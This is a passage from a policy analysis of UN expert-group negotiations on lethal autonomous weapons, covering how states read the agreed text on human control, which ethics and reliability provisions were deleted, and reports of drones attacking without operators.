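This was some progress. The United States had denied a year earlier that human control was a legal duty, but now spoke of "the necessity for control and human judgment in upholding compliance" with humanitarian law. Russia also called human control important for compliance. But neither statement accepts a separate duty to keep humans in control, so a government could argue that control would be unnecessary if a machine could comply with the law by itself.

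Governments also joined the consensus with different ideas of what they had agreed to. Russia said that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control. Turkey put on record that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that "must" in the text refers only to obligations a state already has. On that view, the crew of the radar-hunting munition might satisfy the text by setting only the area, the time and the type of target. The ICRC would want much tighter limits on all three. Panama regretted that the report leaves out guidance on applying control in practice, which might have narrowed the difference.

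The GGE's deletions matter as much. Human Rights Watch found that the final version omits earlier references to ethical considerations, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames pressure from Russia and the United States, among others, but doesn't say who objected to which word. According to IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026), diplomats from the two countries also reportedly removed a provision for humans to review targets selected by AI.

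Two of the deleted ideas, reliability and traceability, are among the five principles the Pentagon adopted for its own AI in 2020. Kamminga had hoped such principles would set an example for other countries. If the United States did help to remove them, it was unwilling to accept its own standards even in a non-binding international text.

Reports suggest that lethal autonomous weapons are already in use. In October 2023, a month before the GGE received its mandate, New Scientist reported that Ukrainian Saker Scout drones had attacked Russian targets without a human operator's involvement. The claim came from the manufacturer, which had an interest in promoting its drones, and outsiders could hardly check it. By November 2026, according to Mills, more than 100 countries were pressing for a binding agreement and pointing to AI-powered weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Not all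 of those weapons would meet the definition of LAWS, but a drone that finds and attacks its own targets clearly would. In den Bosch had warned in March that technology would overtake governments if they waited, and the new mandate runs until 2028.

Kamminga was right that states agree to some extent on human control, and they have now put that agreement in writing, but it is limited. States agree that people must exercise control and judgement so that the use of these weapons complies with existing law, and each government can still decide how much control that requires.
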